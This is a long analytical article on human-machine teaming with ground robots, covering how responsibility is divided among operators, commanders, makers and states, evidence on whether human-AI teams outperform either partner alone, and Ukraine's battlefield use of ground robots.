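# Human-machine teaming in land robotics: how legal, ethical and operational responsibility is divided between operators and autonomous systems

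## Ground robots, mixed teams and three kinds of responsibility

In human-machine teaming, people and partly autonomous machines share a task and adjust to each other. In land forces, the machine is usually an uncrewed ground vehicle, or ground robot, which has nobody aboard and is either driven remotely by a person or steers itself. The operator is the person who directs or supervises one or more of these robots during a mission.

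Armies have used bomb-disposal robots for decades and are now testing more capable and autonomous machines for other work, according to the Royal United Services Institute's report *Uncrewed Ground Systems*. In *Human Machine Teaming*, a short statement of its plans, the British Army aims for more combat mass, a faster tempo and less risk to life, with many cheap machines working beside fewer soldiers.

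When a soldier and a machine share a task, it is less clear who is responsible for the result. If a robot runs over a friendly soldier, one person may have been watching it, another may have sent it, a third may have approved it as safe, and a company may have written its software. Asking which of them was "responsible" mixes up at least three questions: who had to perform or supervise each part of the task, whom a court can punish or order to pay, and who deserves blame.

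### What the robots do

*Uncrewed Ground Systems* (2023), a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), divides a ground robot system into the vehicle, its payload and the remote-control system, which includes the operator, the control interface and the communications link. The payload largely determines what the robot is used for.

Supply is the simplest task. The US Army's Squad Multipurpose Equipment Transport carries up to 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg) and runs for up to 72 hours without resupply, according to *Aerial Drones Change How Wars Are Fought*, a Modern War Institute article by the US Army acquisition officer James Chaney. A small aerial drone typically flies for less than an hour. For casualty evacuation, a ground robot carries a wounded soldier instead of supplies. Reconnaissance robots take cameras or chemical detectors to places where a commander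 would rather not send a person. Mine-clearing robots find and dispose of mines and improvised bombs. For armed support, robots carry a machine gun or grenade launcher, or take explosives into an enemy position on a one-way trip. Ukrainian units already use ground robots for most of these tasks.

Wheeled robots use the least power but cope badly off the road. Tracked robots cope well there, but they are noisy and slow and use a lot of power. Legged robots handle rough ground best, but they are slow and mechanically complex. They can carry only small weapons, so a heavily armed ground robot will have wheels or tracks.

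Most military robots carry no weapon. *Towards Responsible Autonomy* (Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal, 2019), a study for the Dutch defence ministry, cites a count of about 500 known robotic and autonomous systems on land, at sea and in the air. About 30% of them were for the use of force, and about 14% of the total were for offensive use. The debate about "killer robots" concerns that minority. But unarmed robots also raise the question of who is responsible for harm, because a cargo vehicle can crush someone and an evacuation robot can strand its patient.

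### From remote operation to full autonomy

In remote operation, a person continuously steers the robot and works its equipment over a link. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine and bomb-disposal technician, describes one such task in the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. In Afghanistan in 2013, he spent nearly forty minutes driving a Talon robot down a shallow ravine towards a suspected bomb. The robot had four cameras, but none showed clearly what the tracks were about to touch. Rivero had to interpret the scene and make every decision himself. Every few metres he stopped, switched between feeds and tried to build a three-dimensional picture from the grainy images, while the rest of his team sat exposed.

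In supervised autonomy, the robot carries out tasks itself while a person watches and can intervene. This suits supply runs well. The successor to the US Army's transport robot is meant to carry up to 2,500 pounds and, as Chaney reports, to move from remote driving towards greater autonomy. On a supervised run, such a vehicle would follow its route and avoid obstacles while a soldier watched its position and camera feed, ready to stop it.

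That frees the soldier's hands, and perhaps lets one soldier watch several vehicles. The number of robots that one person can supervise adequately is called the span of control. One weakness of supervision is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Supervisors must also be able to intervene in time, which according to Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal depends on the speed of the machine, the information in front of the operator and the delay before the system responds. During a two-second delay, a robot moving at a walking pace of five kilometres an hour travels just under three metres, and a machine gun can fire a burst.

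A fully autonomous robot carries out its whole task, including any use of force assigned to it, without human supervision. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal give the example of a "suicide tank" under development at the Russian arms maker Degtyarev. They quote a description in which the vehicle, once launched, silently finds its own way to a target and explodes. That description is not a test result, and a person still has to launch the vehicle. They add that most advanced militaries agree that a human should at least decide when to start a system and when to shut it down.

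### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe the same differences by a person's place in the "loop", the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, gives the usual definitions in the opening chapter of *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume he edited with Williams. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a function for a while, then stops and waits for human input. With a human on the loop, it performs the function by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. With a human out of the loop, it performs the function and nobody can step in.

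These phrases leave out a lot. "In the loop" describes both Rivero, who controls every movement of his Talon, and a person who only approves a target and leaves the rest to the weapon. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal call the first direct control and the second semi-autonomy. We also can't judge how clever or dangerous a machine is from the absence of a human. Scharre compares a mine with a toaster. Both run on simple mechanical switches and have the human out of the loop once they are set, but they perform different tasks.

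He concludes that autonomy belongs to functions, not whole vehicles, which seems right. A self-driving car drives itself, but the passenger chooses where to go. A tracked robot with a camera mast and a machine gun could involve the operator differently in each function. It follows a route that the operator has drawn, and the operator can halt it, so the human is on the loop for driving. Its software scans the camera picture and marks people and vehicles faster than anyone could check, so in practice the human is out of the loop for searching. The gun does nothing until the operator chooses a target and fires, so the human is in the loop for firing. Neither "autonomous" nor "remote-controlled" correctly describes the whole robot. The functions also affect one another. An operator who sees only the figures that the software has marked makes a real decision, but from a selection made by someone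 else's code.

Documents also differ in what they mean by autonomy. UNIDIR's primer uses "autonomy" for navigation and the identification of objects, and expressly excludes the weapon. US defence policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition includes weapons that a supervisor can override, so an autonomous weapon need not be fully autonomous in the sense above. Scharre counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing supervised defensive weapons of this type, including systems that protect ground vehicles against incoming fire too fast for a human to respond to.

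A robot's level of autonomy can change during a mission without anyone choosing it. If the robot loses its radio link in a ditch, the operator can no longer halt it and goes from being on the loop to out of the loop. The robot then follows its fallback behaviour, which someone has chosen in advance for when it loses its link or meets a situation it cannot handle. Scharre lists the options for armed aircraft, which include flying home, striking targets approved beforehand, hunting for new targets and firing back under attack. A ground robot can also stop.

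### Operational, legal and ethical responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to distinguish four meanings of "responsible", and *Hart on Responsibility* examines them. The captain's role made him responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He was also responsible for the loss of the ship in the causal sense, because he got drunk every night. Rumours that he was insane raised the question of capacity, which is whether he could answer for his conduct at all. The fourth sense, liability, concerns whether the law may punish him or make him pay compensation.

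With the captain all of this concerns one man. With a robot it spreads over many people, and three kinds of responsibility need separating.

Operational responsibility is what Hart calls role responsibility, the duty to steer, watch, approve, maintain or report. Orders and procedures assign it in advance, and a person can have it without having done anything wrong.

Legal responsibility concerns consequences that a court or another authority can impose. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal distinguish the duty to act with due care, the public assessment of whether someone did so (accountability), and the legal consequences that follow (liability). For example, a driver who hits a pedestrian on purpose faces criminal law, while one who loses control of the car will more probably pay damages. International humanitarian law is the main body of rules on how armed conflict is conducted. It obliges most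 states to carry out a weapons review, a legal examination of a new weapon before its use. Criminal law adds command responsibility, which makes a commander criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that he or she failed to prevent or punish.

Ethical responsibility is about who deserves blame, and blame requires someone who can answer for what they did. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, uses "basic responsibility" for the ability to explain oneself as a rational being, either by a justification (there was good reason to do it) or by an excuse (there was good reason to be frightened or confused enough to do it). In his example, A hits B, who falls and knocks C over. B has no reasons to give for knocking C over, any more than a falling fridge would. But if B could have saved C by shouting, it makes sense to ask B why he kept quiet.

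Present-day robots are like the fridge. An engineer can explain a robot's movements from its logs and code, but the robot cannot justify or excuse them. The operator whose link drops is more like B. She did not steer the robot into anybody, but it is fair to ask why she sent it behind a building where links often fail.

An invented case shows how legal, ethical and operational responsibility can fall on different people. A supply robot is driving itself to a forward position at night. A corporal supervises it and three other robots on one screen. Her company commander ordered four robots per operator, although the unit's trials had supported two. A recent software update has made the robot worse at detecting people who are lying down. The manufacturer's staff saw signs of this but did not pass them on. The robot runs over a wounded civilian while the corporal is looking at another feed.

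The corporal is operationally responsible for the failure, because watching that robot was her job. In law, a war-crimes prosecutor would generally have to show that someone acted intentionally or recklessly, which looks difficult in her case. If the family receives money, it will most likely come from the state that sent the robot. Most of the moral blame, though, seems to belong to the commander and to the staff who kept quiet. If the corporal had been asleep, a good part of that blame would be hers.

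Sometimes a machine may cause harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. This is called a responsibility gap. Many who worry about such gaps ask for meaningful human control, which requires that people understand and influence a system enough to answer for what it does. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal found in 2019 that states had no agreed definition of the term.

### Who may have to answer

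Six parties recur in these disputes.

- The operator steers or supervises the robot, and is usually the last person able to stop it.
- The unit leader, typically a sergeant or junior officer, decides where the robot goes, who supervises it and what else that person has to do meanwhile.
- The commander sets the purpose of the mission and the limits on force. Many armies work by mission command, in which the superior states the purpose and limits and the subordinate chooses how to act. A robot cannot take on a purpose in that way, so someone has to turn it into routes, boundaries and settings.
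- The tester establishes what the robot does under realistic conditions and whether it is fit for use.
- The manufacturer, including its programmers and suppliers, designs the robot and often updates it after delivery. Its staff mostly work outside the military chain of command.
- The state buys the robot, reviews it if it is a weapon, and answers to other states for what its forces do.

As robots become more autonomous, influence shifts to those further down this list. Scharre argues that when a weapon selects its own targets, control over the decision to engage a particular target passes from the soldier on the battlefield to the engineers and testers who set the target specifications in advance. The robot itself is not on the list. The European Parliament once proposed considering a form of "electronic" legal personhood for civilian robots, which met a mixed reception, but Chavannes and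 Arkhipov-Goyal hold that with present technology humans bear both legal and ethical responsibility.

### Why land is harder than air or sea

UNIDIR judged ground systems less developed than aerial and maritime ones, and much of this gap is due to the environment in which they operate. Chaney observes that air is continuous and mostly empty, so satellite guidance and fairly simple collision avoidance cover much of what an aircraft needs to navigate. A ground robot has to handle slopes, vegetation, trenches, rubble, mud and snow, often with dust or rain making the task harder. A patch of grass may cover solid ground or a ditch, and a mistake that an aircraft could fix with a small correction can tip a ground vehicle over.

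The terrain also breaks radio links. Rivero's team regularly lost contact with its robot behind buildings and in ditches, and this was the most common cause of mission failure. The team leader then had to walk up and disarm the bomb by hand, which was the risk the robot was there to remove. An enemy can also jam the radio link or the satellite signal, or trick the sensors into detecting obstacles that do not exist. Ground robots can at least halt behind cover and wait, which small drones cannot do for long. But halting is a poor fallback when the robot is carrying a casualty or blocking the only track the rest of the unit can use.

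Sensors at sea or in the air mostly detect ships and aircraft, while those on land detect individuals on foot, often in towns where fighters and residents use the same streets. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to spare anyone who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture. A person's status can change in seconds, for example when a rifleman drops his weapon and raises his hands. Scharre interprets the law to mean that a weapon unable to make these distinctions is unlawful wherever its users can expect to need them, so the same armed robot might be lawful in empty desert but unlawful in a village.

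In a mixed team, friendly soldiers are also close by, sometimes within a few metres of the vehicle's tracks and muzzle. They dismount, take cover and cross in front of it, so they can be the first people harmed by an error in driving or identification. RUSI considered ground robots unsuited to close combat on foot in complex terrain, mainly because they are slow and have difficulty navigating it. It recommended using them at a distance from the enemy and in rear areas, and warned that managing them might increase the number of soldiers needed.

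## Why teams are argued to outperform robots acting alone

Partly because of these difficulties, armies plan to put ground robots into units with soldiers instead of sending them out alone. In the briefing slides *Ground Robotics*, Scharre says that a commander can take more risks with an uncrewed vehicle, but that the vehicle has no human brain on board and depends on a radio link or its own automation. Scharre's solution is human-machine teaming.

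Australian major general Mick Ryan wrote *Human-Machine Teaming for Future Ground Forces* (2018) for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. The same year, the UK Ministry of Defence published Joint Concept Note 1/18, which guides British planning for robots and AI up to 2035. Both mainly argue that teams will have an advantage in land forces. *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a report by the American research organisation RAND for US Army Futures Command, examines what could go wrong when the Army tries to build such teams.

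### Different strengths and different mistakes

The basic argument is that people and machines make different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's. James Ryseff, a policy analyst at RAND, explains it in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (2024). Machines often do better at tasks that involve huge amounts of data, accurate repetition or very fast reactions, while people often do better at tasks that depend on context or unwritten knowledge. For example, software may find a battalion of enemy vehicles in an image, but a person is better placed to work out why the enemy commander put them there.

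These differences help only if developers train the machine for the right job. Ryseff's example is software that detects improvised bombs. The easiest version to train recognises badly camouflaged bombs, which soldiers can already see. Another version might combine several sensors to detect bombs that soldiers would miss. This second version could find far fewer bombs in a test and still be more useful to the team, so an army that scored the software by itself would choose the less useful one.

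The ministry's main illustration is a 2005 chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two amateurs with three computers won it against grandmasters who also had computers. The former world champion Garry Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing their machines to look deeply into positions. He thought their better process had outweighed the grandmasters' greater strength as players.

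One chess tournament is weak evidence about how military teams would perform, because chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board. Computers have also improved since 2005. The ministry's note mentions AlphaZero, a program that reached the highest level of chess in four hours by playing only against itself. Kasparov's example doesn't show whether two amateurs would add anything to a program like that.

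A better reason for keeping people in the team is that they cope with situations nobody prepared for. The ministry observes that software tends to fail on data very different from its training data, and that it often fails completely rather than gradually. People adapt skills they already have, and an imperfect response usually works better than none. In the note's example of an assault on foot in a town, a soldier has to judge whether a figure with a gun is a combatant or a child who has picked it up. The soldier also opens doors, climbs ladders and shifts debris almost by instinct. All of this is extremely difficult or impossible for robots.

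The ministry cites British government research on varying a machine's autonomy and lessons from incidents with automated US air defences. It concludes that well-designed human involvement helps to guard against unexpected catastrophic errors. Incidents with real weapons are better evidence for an army than chess, though an air-defence battery has little in common with a robot in a trench. The ministry also limited its argument to narrow AI, meaning software built for specific tasks, and expected its assumptions to fail if machines approached general intelligence. AI has advanced a great deal since 2018, so armies should check the claim again for each task.

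### Danger, tedium and numbers

Robots can also take over dangerous and tedious work. Ryan's *How to Plan for the Coming Era of Human-Machine Teaming*, in Defense One, gives vehicle repair and simple transport as examples. Officials quoted in the U.S. Army's *Future of human-machine integration must bring right mix of robotic elements* add refuelling and port work, which would free soldiers for tasks that need more thought. The U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* describes shifting a squad's burden onto a robot so the squad can stay in contact with the enemy for longer. Ryseff reports that the Army also hopes to send autonomous machines ahead to do dangerous reconnaissance and break through obstacles, so that soldiers don't die in the first contact.

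These are good reasons to use robots, but not necessarily to team them with people. A fully autonomous supply vehicle would spare its driver just as well as a supervised one. Ryseff adds that robots doing the same jobs in place of people would not revolutionise warfare. Supervision can also offset some of the benefit. Ryan warns that an infantry soldier might have to look after several air and ground vehicles while fighting as part of a human team, which would be a severe mental load in combat.

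Armies also hope to gain strength without adding soldiers. RUSI's *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* presents teams as a response to opponents who could match British and American forces in quality and have more mass in some areas. Brigadier General Geoffrey Norman of the US Army, quoted by the military communications association AFCEA, wants formations to "fight bigger than themselves" without many more crewed vehicles. The UK ministry expects cheap machines to absorb losses that no army would accept among its people. Ryan went furthest, suggesting that a capable battlegroup in 2030 might have as few as 250 to 300 soldiers and several thousand robots, or roughly ten robots per soldier. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, quoted his forecast, which he gave with a warning about information overload.

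*AI & Robots Crush Foes In Army Wargame* (Breaking Defense, 2019) describes a 2019 computer simulation at Fort Benning, Georgia, in which an officer commanded an infantry platoon with drones and ground robots in nearly a dozen battles. The platoon repeatedly beat defenders three times its number without losing a soldier. *Robots humble US Army in wargames* (Asia Times, 2019) reports that 40 attackers on foot faced about 120 defenders, a task the Army would normally give to a battalion of over 600. Both outlets reported that combat power increased about tenfold.

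The reported tenfold gain matched the Army's goal. The experiment's name, "10x", stood for platoons that would be ten times more effective and decide ten times faster, according to Inside Defense's *AI enabled platoon achieves extended range dominance Ft. Benning*. The U.S. Army's *The 10x Tank Platoon* later called it the most important simulation experiment in the history of the organisations that ran it. But simulated robots are as reliable as the simulation's designers make them, and they get stuck only on obstacles that someone has modelled. The reported gain also compares soldiers who have robots with soldiers who don't, so we can't tell from it what the robots could have done alone.

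Good soldiers and good robots do not automatically make a good team. RAND compares building such a team with building a cohesive human unit. In the best small units, soldiers recognise each other in the dark by outline and walk, and the best staffs gradually absorb their commander's style and needs. RAND expects armies to draw on civilian experience with AI, but to have to adapt it substantially. This is a reason to expect slow progress, but it does not show that teams outperform robots acting alone.

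A survey of 357 West Point cadets, described by the Modern War Institute, suggests that much work remains before soldiers and robots can operate as teams. The cadets reported extremely high trust in one another. Most thought they could complete a task with a robot, but they tended to see it more as a tool than as a teammate. About three in four had never used a robot in training.

### What counts as outperforming

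Whether a human-machine team performs better depends on what it is compared with. Researchers call it human augmentation when the team performs a task better than the person alone. The team shows synergy only if it performs better than both the person alone and the machine alone.

A team outperforms a robot acting alone if the team's performance (T) is greater than the robot's (A). This is easy when the robot is poor, but the soldier might then have done better without it. Synergy is a stricter test because the team must outperform both the robot alone and the soldier alone.

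Suppose a test route contains 100 buried bombs. A soldier alone finds 70, a machine alone finds 80, and the two together find 76. The machine has helped the soldier, but there is no synergy, because the team finds four fewer bombs than the machine would alone. The team would have to find at least 81 to pass the stricter test of synergy.

A soldier and a machine can find more bombs together than the machine finds alone only if the soldier detects some that the machine misses. Suppose that, out of 100 buried bombs, the soldier misses 30 and the machine misses 20. If the soldier also misses all 20 that the machine misses, the team can find at most 80. If only 5 bombs escape both, at least one partner detects each of the other 95. To find all 95, the soldier has to accept the machine's correct detections and add the bombs it missed. The pair could instead dig wherever either of them raised an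 alarm, but they would then also dig at every false alarm.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) builds a mathematical theory around these two conditions. One term represents how much human and machine errors overlap, and another represents how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, since a team needs to know whose judgement to follow in each case. The paper connects the first term with earlier research in which social influence made people's judgements more alike and could reduce group accuracy. Similarly, a soldier who sees the machine's marks before looking at the road could end up missing more of the same bombs as the machine.

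### What the experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) applied the stricter test in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) with a plan registered in advance. From 5,126 papers they selected 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. This gave 370 comparisons.

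The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted every difference into Hedges' g. This is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A g of zero means no difference, 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium.

On average, teams outperformed the person alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two partners by 0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). So the AI usually helped people, but on the measures used, letting the stronger partner work alone would have been better on average.

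The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. Where people did better alone, teams beat both partners, with a g of 0.46. Where the AI did better alone, teams did worse than the AI, with a g of −0.54. One experiment in the collection shows both patterns. It used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy on different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
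|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, while people who are bad at it overrule the machine in the wrong places. The meta-analysis doesn't directly test this explanation of the pattern.

Results also varied by type of task. Teams did worse than the better partner by 0.27 when participants chose among fixed options, but better by 0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. That gain is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Much of a ground robot operator's work is closer to choosing among fixed options, such as deciding whether a shape is a person, whether a track is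 passable or whether to stop.

These results are more relevant to some military tasks than to others. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after input from the AI. This resembles an operator approving a target suggested by software much more than a supply run on which the robot carries the load and avoids rocks while a soldier decides where it should go. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The average effect in these was positive, at 0.22, but with only four comparisons the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

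The meta-analysis also excluded tasks that neither partner could do alone, and some military teams may be most useful for those tasks. Its results varied greatly between experiments, so the average predicts little about any particular team.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a later paper on how people oversee AI, points out that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023. It also describes a 2021 experiment in which Liu and colleagues used examples unlike those in the AI's training data, where people should be especially useful if they handle the unfamiliar better. On three difficult tasks, however, the teams did not beat the AI alone. This shows that adding a person is not enough to make a machine safe in unfamiliar conditions, though it doesn't refute the ministry's argument about towns and children with guns.

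Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents search for new studies, read them and extract the numbers, so the analysis can update automatically. The run of 26 October 2026 covered 420 papers. Teams beat people alone by 0.53, close to the earlier figure. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, teams fell short of the better partner by 0.35, a gap that more capable AI had not closed.

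In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work did better against both the person alone and the better partner. This may be the most useful result for land robotics, because many ground robots are meant to take on part of a person's work. But the result is only an association, since experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

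It is less clear whether explanations from the AI help. Many military research programmes try to make AI explain its outputs so that soldiers know when to trust it. Ryseff thinks this is a mistake, because studies have repeatedly found that explanations make people defer to the AI without making the team more accurate. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations. In the 2026 analysis, teams improved more on the performance of the person alone when the AI gave explanations, though this too is only an association.

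*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found synergy when participants managed stock with advice from a standard planning algorithm and a language model. Averaged over three scenarios, the team scored 0.534, about 10% higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of the two alternatives, a person with the algorithm or a language model with the algorithm. Supply planning is the military counterpart of stock control, but the experiment did not test people under combat stress or sleep deprivation.

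### The case for full autonomy

These results give advocates of full autonomy a serious argument. If a machine does a task better alone, a person who can overrule it may make the outcome worse. Ryseff argues that if the US Defense Department's human-machine teams perform worse than machines acting alone, the department will have to choose between letting AI act without oversight and giving an advantage to opponents with fewer scruples. He wants to avoid that choice by building better teams.

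Speed strengthens the argument. Ryan wrote in Defense One that the human was becoming the slowest element in decision-making, and that armies might have to delegate more functions to autonomous systems. The UK ministry expects opposing AI systems to detect and deceive each other faster than human-operated defences can follow. Machines also don't get tired or lose concentration, as long as they have power. A surprise attack can shock a human commander into paralysis but not a machine, although the ministry adds that an automated system will not show initiative in response.

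Jamming is another reason, because a more autonomous robot needs less contact with its operator. The ministry imagines ordering a machine to go to a location, watch a given area, report enemy units and otherwise send only a status update every three days. Such a machine sends very little data and can keep working through long interruptions in communication.

The shortage of operators is another argument for teaming. If every robot needs one person's constant attention, a battlegroup with 3,000 robots needs at least 3,000 operators, plus soldiers for every other task. Ryan's proposed force could not work by remote operation, and people can closely supervise only a few machines at once. Robots therefore add strength without adding soldiers only if they need little human attention. This creates a tension in the case for teaming, because each robot benefits less from human judgement as it gets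 less attention.

The ministry accepts that some highly automated weapons might one day comply better than people with the legal rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants and avoiding disproportionate harm. A state might then find it hard to justify not using them. The note gives no example of a weapon that already complies better than people.

These arguments are strong for particular functions but weaker for whole missions. Jamming is a good reason to let a robot steer itself home, but it doesn't by itself justify letting the robot choose whom to shoot. A defensive system may have to fire at an incoming rocket before anyone can react, while a patrol deciding whether to enter a building can often wait for an answer.

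Average scores also weight all errors equally. Suppose a machine alone makes five mistakes in a hundred decisions and a team makes seven. If the machine's five include shooting a surrendering soldier, and the team's seven are all needless stops, most commanders would prefer the team. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that outperforming a person working alone can be the right standard for a team where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. For weapons used near civilians, that exception could matter more than the average.

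Still, the person has to be able to prevent serious mistakes. A tired supervisor with a poor view of the situation and two seconds to respond may add delay without improving safety. The value of having a person involved depends on how often they catch a serious error the machine would have made and how often they introduce a new one, so advocates of full autonomy are right that a human presence has no value by itself.

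### Which land tasks favour which arrangement

Much of the best evidence comes from laboratory and online experiments. The participants in the 2024 meta-analysis included doctors, students and people doing paid online tasks, and neither meta-analysis set out to study soldiers with ground robots. Research with soldiers has often measured things other than performance, such as trust. Mezzacappa (2025), in *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, describes US Army work since 2023 on how to measure soldiers' trust in such systems. Trust affects whether soldiers use a robot, but soldiers can trust a robot that performs badly. The following matches between task and arrangement are therefore inferences, and field trials could overturn them.

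The clearest case for full autonomy on land is defence against incoming rockets and grenades. People react too slowly for this task, and it is narrow enough that the sensors can look for a specific kind of object. People can still decide when to switch the system on, and they can keep friendly soldiers out of its way.

Supply runs suit supervised autonomy. The ministry's rule of thumb is that machines do well at tasks people can define with clear rules, and following a known track fits that description better than most work near the front. The robot can drive and carry the load while a soldier chooses the destination and handles problems such as a washed-out bridge. If the enemy is jamming the link, the case is stronger for letting the robot finish the trip alone. More human attention seems justified when a casualty is aboard, because the patient's condition can change on the way.

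Surveillance is harder to divide between soldier and machine. Machines can watch a treeline all night without tiring, and AFCEA reports Norman's view that surveillance and defence are the missions that suit them best, but someone still has to work out what a sighting means. If the software identifies vehicles better than the soldier does, the experiments suggest that letting the soldier overrule each identification could reduce accuracy. It would make more sense for the machine to identify the vehicles and for the soldier to interpret why they are there. To find out which is better at identification, an army has to test the soldier and the software separately, and the answer may change with the weather or a software update.

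Soldiers and a robot searching for bombs together have a good chance of outperforming either alone if the robot detects bombs the soldiers cannot see. If it mostly finds obvious bombs, the soldiers gain little except distance from the blast. That distance may be reason enough to send the robot, but detection scores do not measure it.

People should lead an assault through buildings. Norman thinks attack manoeuvres could be beyond what robots can now do, and the ministry expects such work to be among the last that armies automate. Robots can carry ammunition, look round a corner or go first through a gap. A robot clearing the building alone would need to climb the stairs, open the doors and recognise a frightened resident, and a failure at any of these would end the mission or kill someone.

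## How Ukraine uses ground robots and who controls them

The war in Ukraine has produced the largest body of wartime experience with ground robots, mostly in transport. In *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, the policy researcher Bidochko (2026) reports on the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion for ground robots. About 95% of the brigade's robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and only 2% are combat. Supply and evacuation seem to suit supervised autonomy, but Ukrainian crews still do most of this work by remote operation.

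Ukraine uses robots this way because aerial drones can find and attack almost anything that moves within about 20 kilometres of the front. Trucks can no longer reach many positions in this "kill zone", and some soldiers have had to walk up to 25 kilometres to reach or leave theirs.

### Orders, deliveries and missions

In April 2026 President Zelenskyy ordered the supply of 50,000 ground robots to the military, according to Ryan (2026). That number is a target. C4ISRNET's *Near Russian border, NATO grapples with ground robots in combat* (2026) described a plan to buy 25,000 by the end of June. By late July the state procurement agency had signed contracts for more than 22,000, according to Delo.ua's *Закупівлі зросли майже вдвічі* (2026).

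The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine gave the same figure in August in *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026), and said it was nearly twice the total for all of 2025. It did not say how many of these robots had reached the army. The defence minister claimed that deliveries in 2025 exceeded 100% of the armed forces' order, according to ArmyInform's *Exceeded 100% of the Armed Forces order* (2026), but we can't compare that percentage with the 2026 contracts without knowing the size of the order.

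The ministry counted 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 19,969 in July, and the total for the year passed 100,000 by 20 August. Part of this growth may come from better reporting, because the number of units that reported robot missions rose from 117 to 230 in five months, according to Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions*. Units also have a reason to report, since they earn points for verified missions and can exchange the points for equipment. As Bidochko describes it, the points system verifies completed missions, so it may not show how many robots set out and never arrived.

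### The assault near Lyptsi

In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only ground and aerial drones in the first wave. The brigade commander had given his units a week to organise it. Staff officers used high-resolution images to plan exact routes and updated them almost daily, because one rainstorm could make the ground impassable. The units rehearsed three times and moved the drones to their starting points two days before the attack.

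The operation involved around 30 drones and fewer than 100 soldiers, according to an officer who took part, cited in Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025). Each drone had its own pilot. The pilots worked from different places and coordinated through a shared video feed. One ground robot fired a machine gun at the Russian position. Another drove up to the position and exploded, which also blew away the trees that had hidden it from the aerial drones. Some aerial drones kept watch while others dropped munitions or flew into their targets. The attack took one or two hours, and then infantry moved in and secured the position.

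People steered every machine in the Lyptsi assault, which Ukrainians call robot-only, and soldiers had to occupy the ground. Counting planners and support staff, the assault involved fewer than 100 soldiers for around 30 drones, or up to three people per machine.

Nearly everything known about the results comes from the brigade. In *Ukraine’s First Robot-Only Assault*, from the state-run outlet UNITED24 Media, brigade members say they intercepted panicked Russian messages and lost no drones to Russian fire, though one ground robot got stuck and an armed one bogged down on the way back. When the attack became public, the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024) could cite only a brigade spokesperson, who did not specify the date or the positions destroyed.

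The participants also defined success differently. The Kyiv Independent reports that success meant every drone reaching and hitting its target. But in NDTV's *How Ground Robots Became Ukraine's New Frontline Force*, one planner said the minimum goal was for a single robot to reach the enemy position. The assault met that minimum, but it may have missed the full goal if the stuck robot had not yet reached a target.

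### Operation Vivaldi

Operation Vivaldi tested robots and infantry together on a much larger scale. Ukraine's Third Army Corps fought it around Lyman, in northern Donetsk, from May to October 2026 and revealed it in September. Reuters journalists interviewed six participants for The Straits Times' *Operation Vivaldi*.

The corps first hunted down small groups of Russian soldiers who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines. Mid-range drones hit supply routes and command posts dozens of miles behind the front, while air-defence units shot at Russian reconnaissance drones to keep Russian commanders from seeing the preparations. A first assault drew Russian defenders to one part of the front while other units prepared the main attack elsewhere.

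Remotely controlled ground robots then attacked with machine guns, grenade launchers and explosives, and others cleared mines. The corps claimed that robots cleared more than 29 kilometres of mined routes in two nights, according to Srugim's *מבצע ויוואלדי*, an Israeli news report. Heavy aerial drones also carried exploding robots about ten kilometres behind Russian lines, which spared the robots a long drive through mines and drone attacks. Ryan also lists reconnaissance, deception, flank security and casualty evacuation among the robots' tasks.

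Small teams of infantry followed. Aerial drones struck dugouts that commanders considered too dangerous for soldiers to enter first, and electronic jamming protected the advance from Russian drones. Ryan concludes that the robots became part of combined-arms warfare, in which infantry, artillery and other forces support one another, but did not totally replace it.

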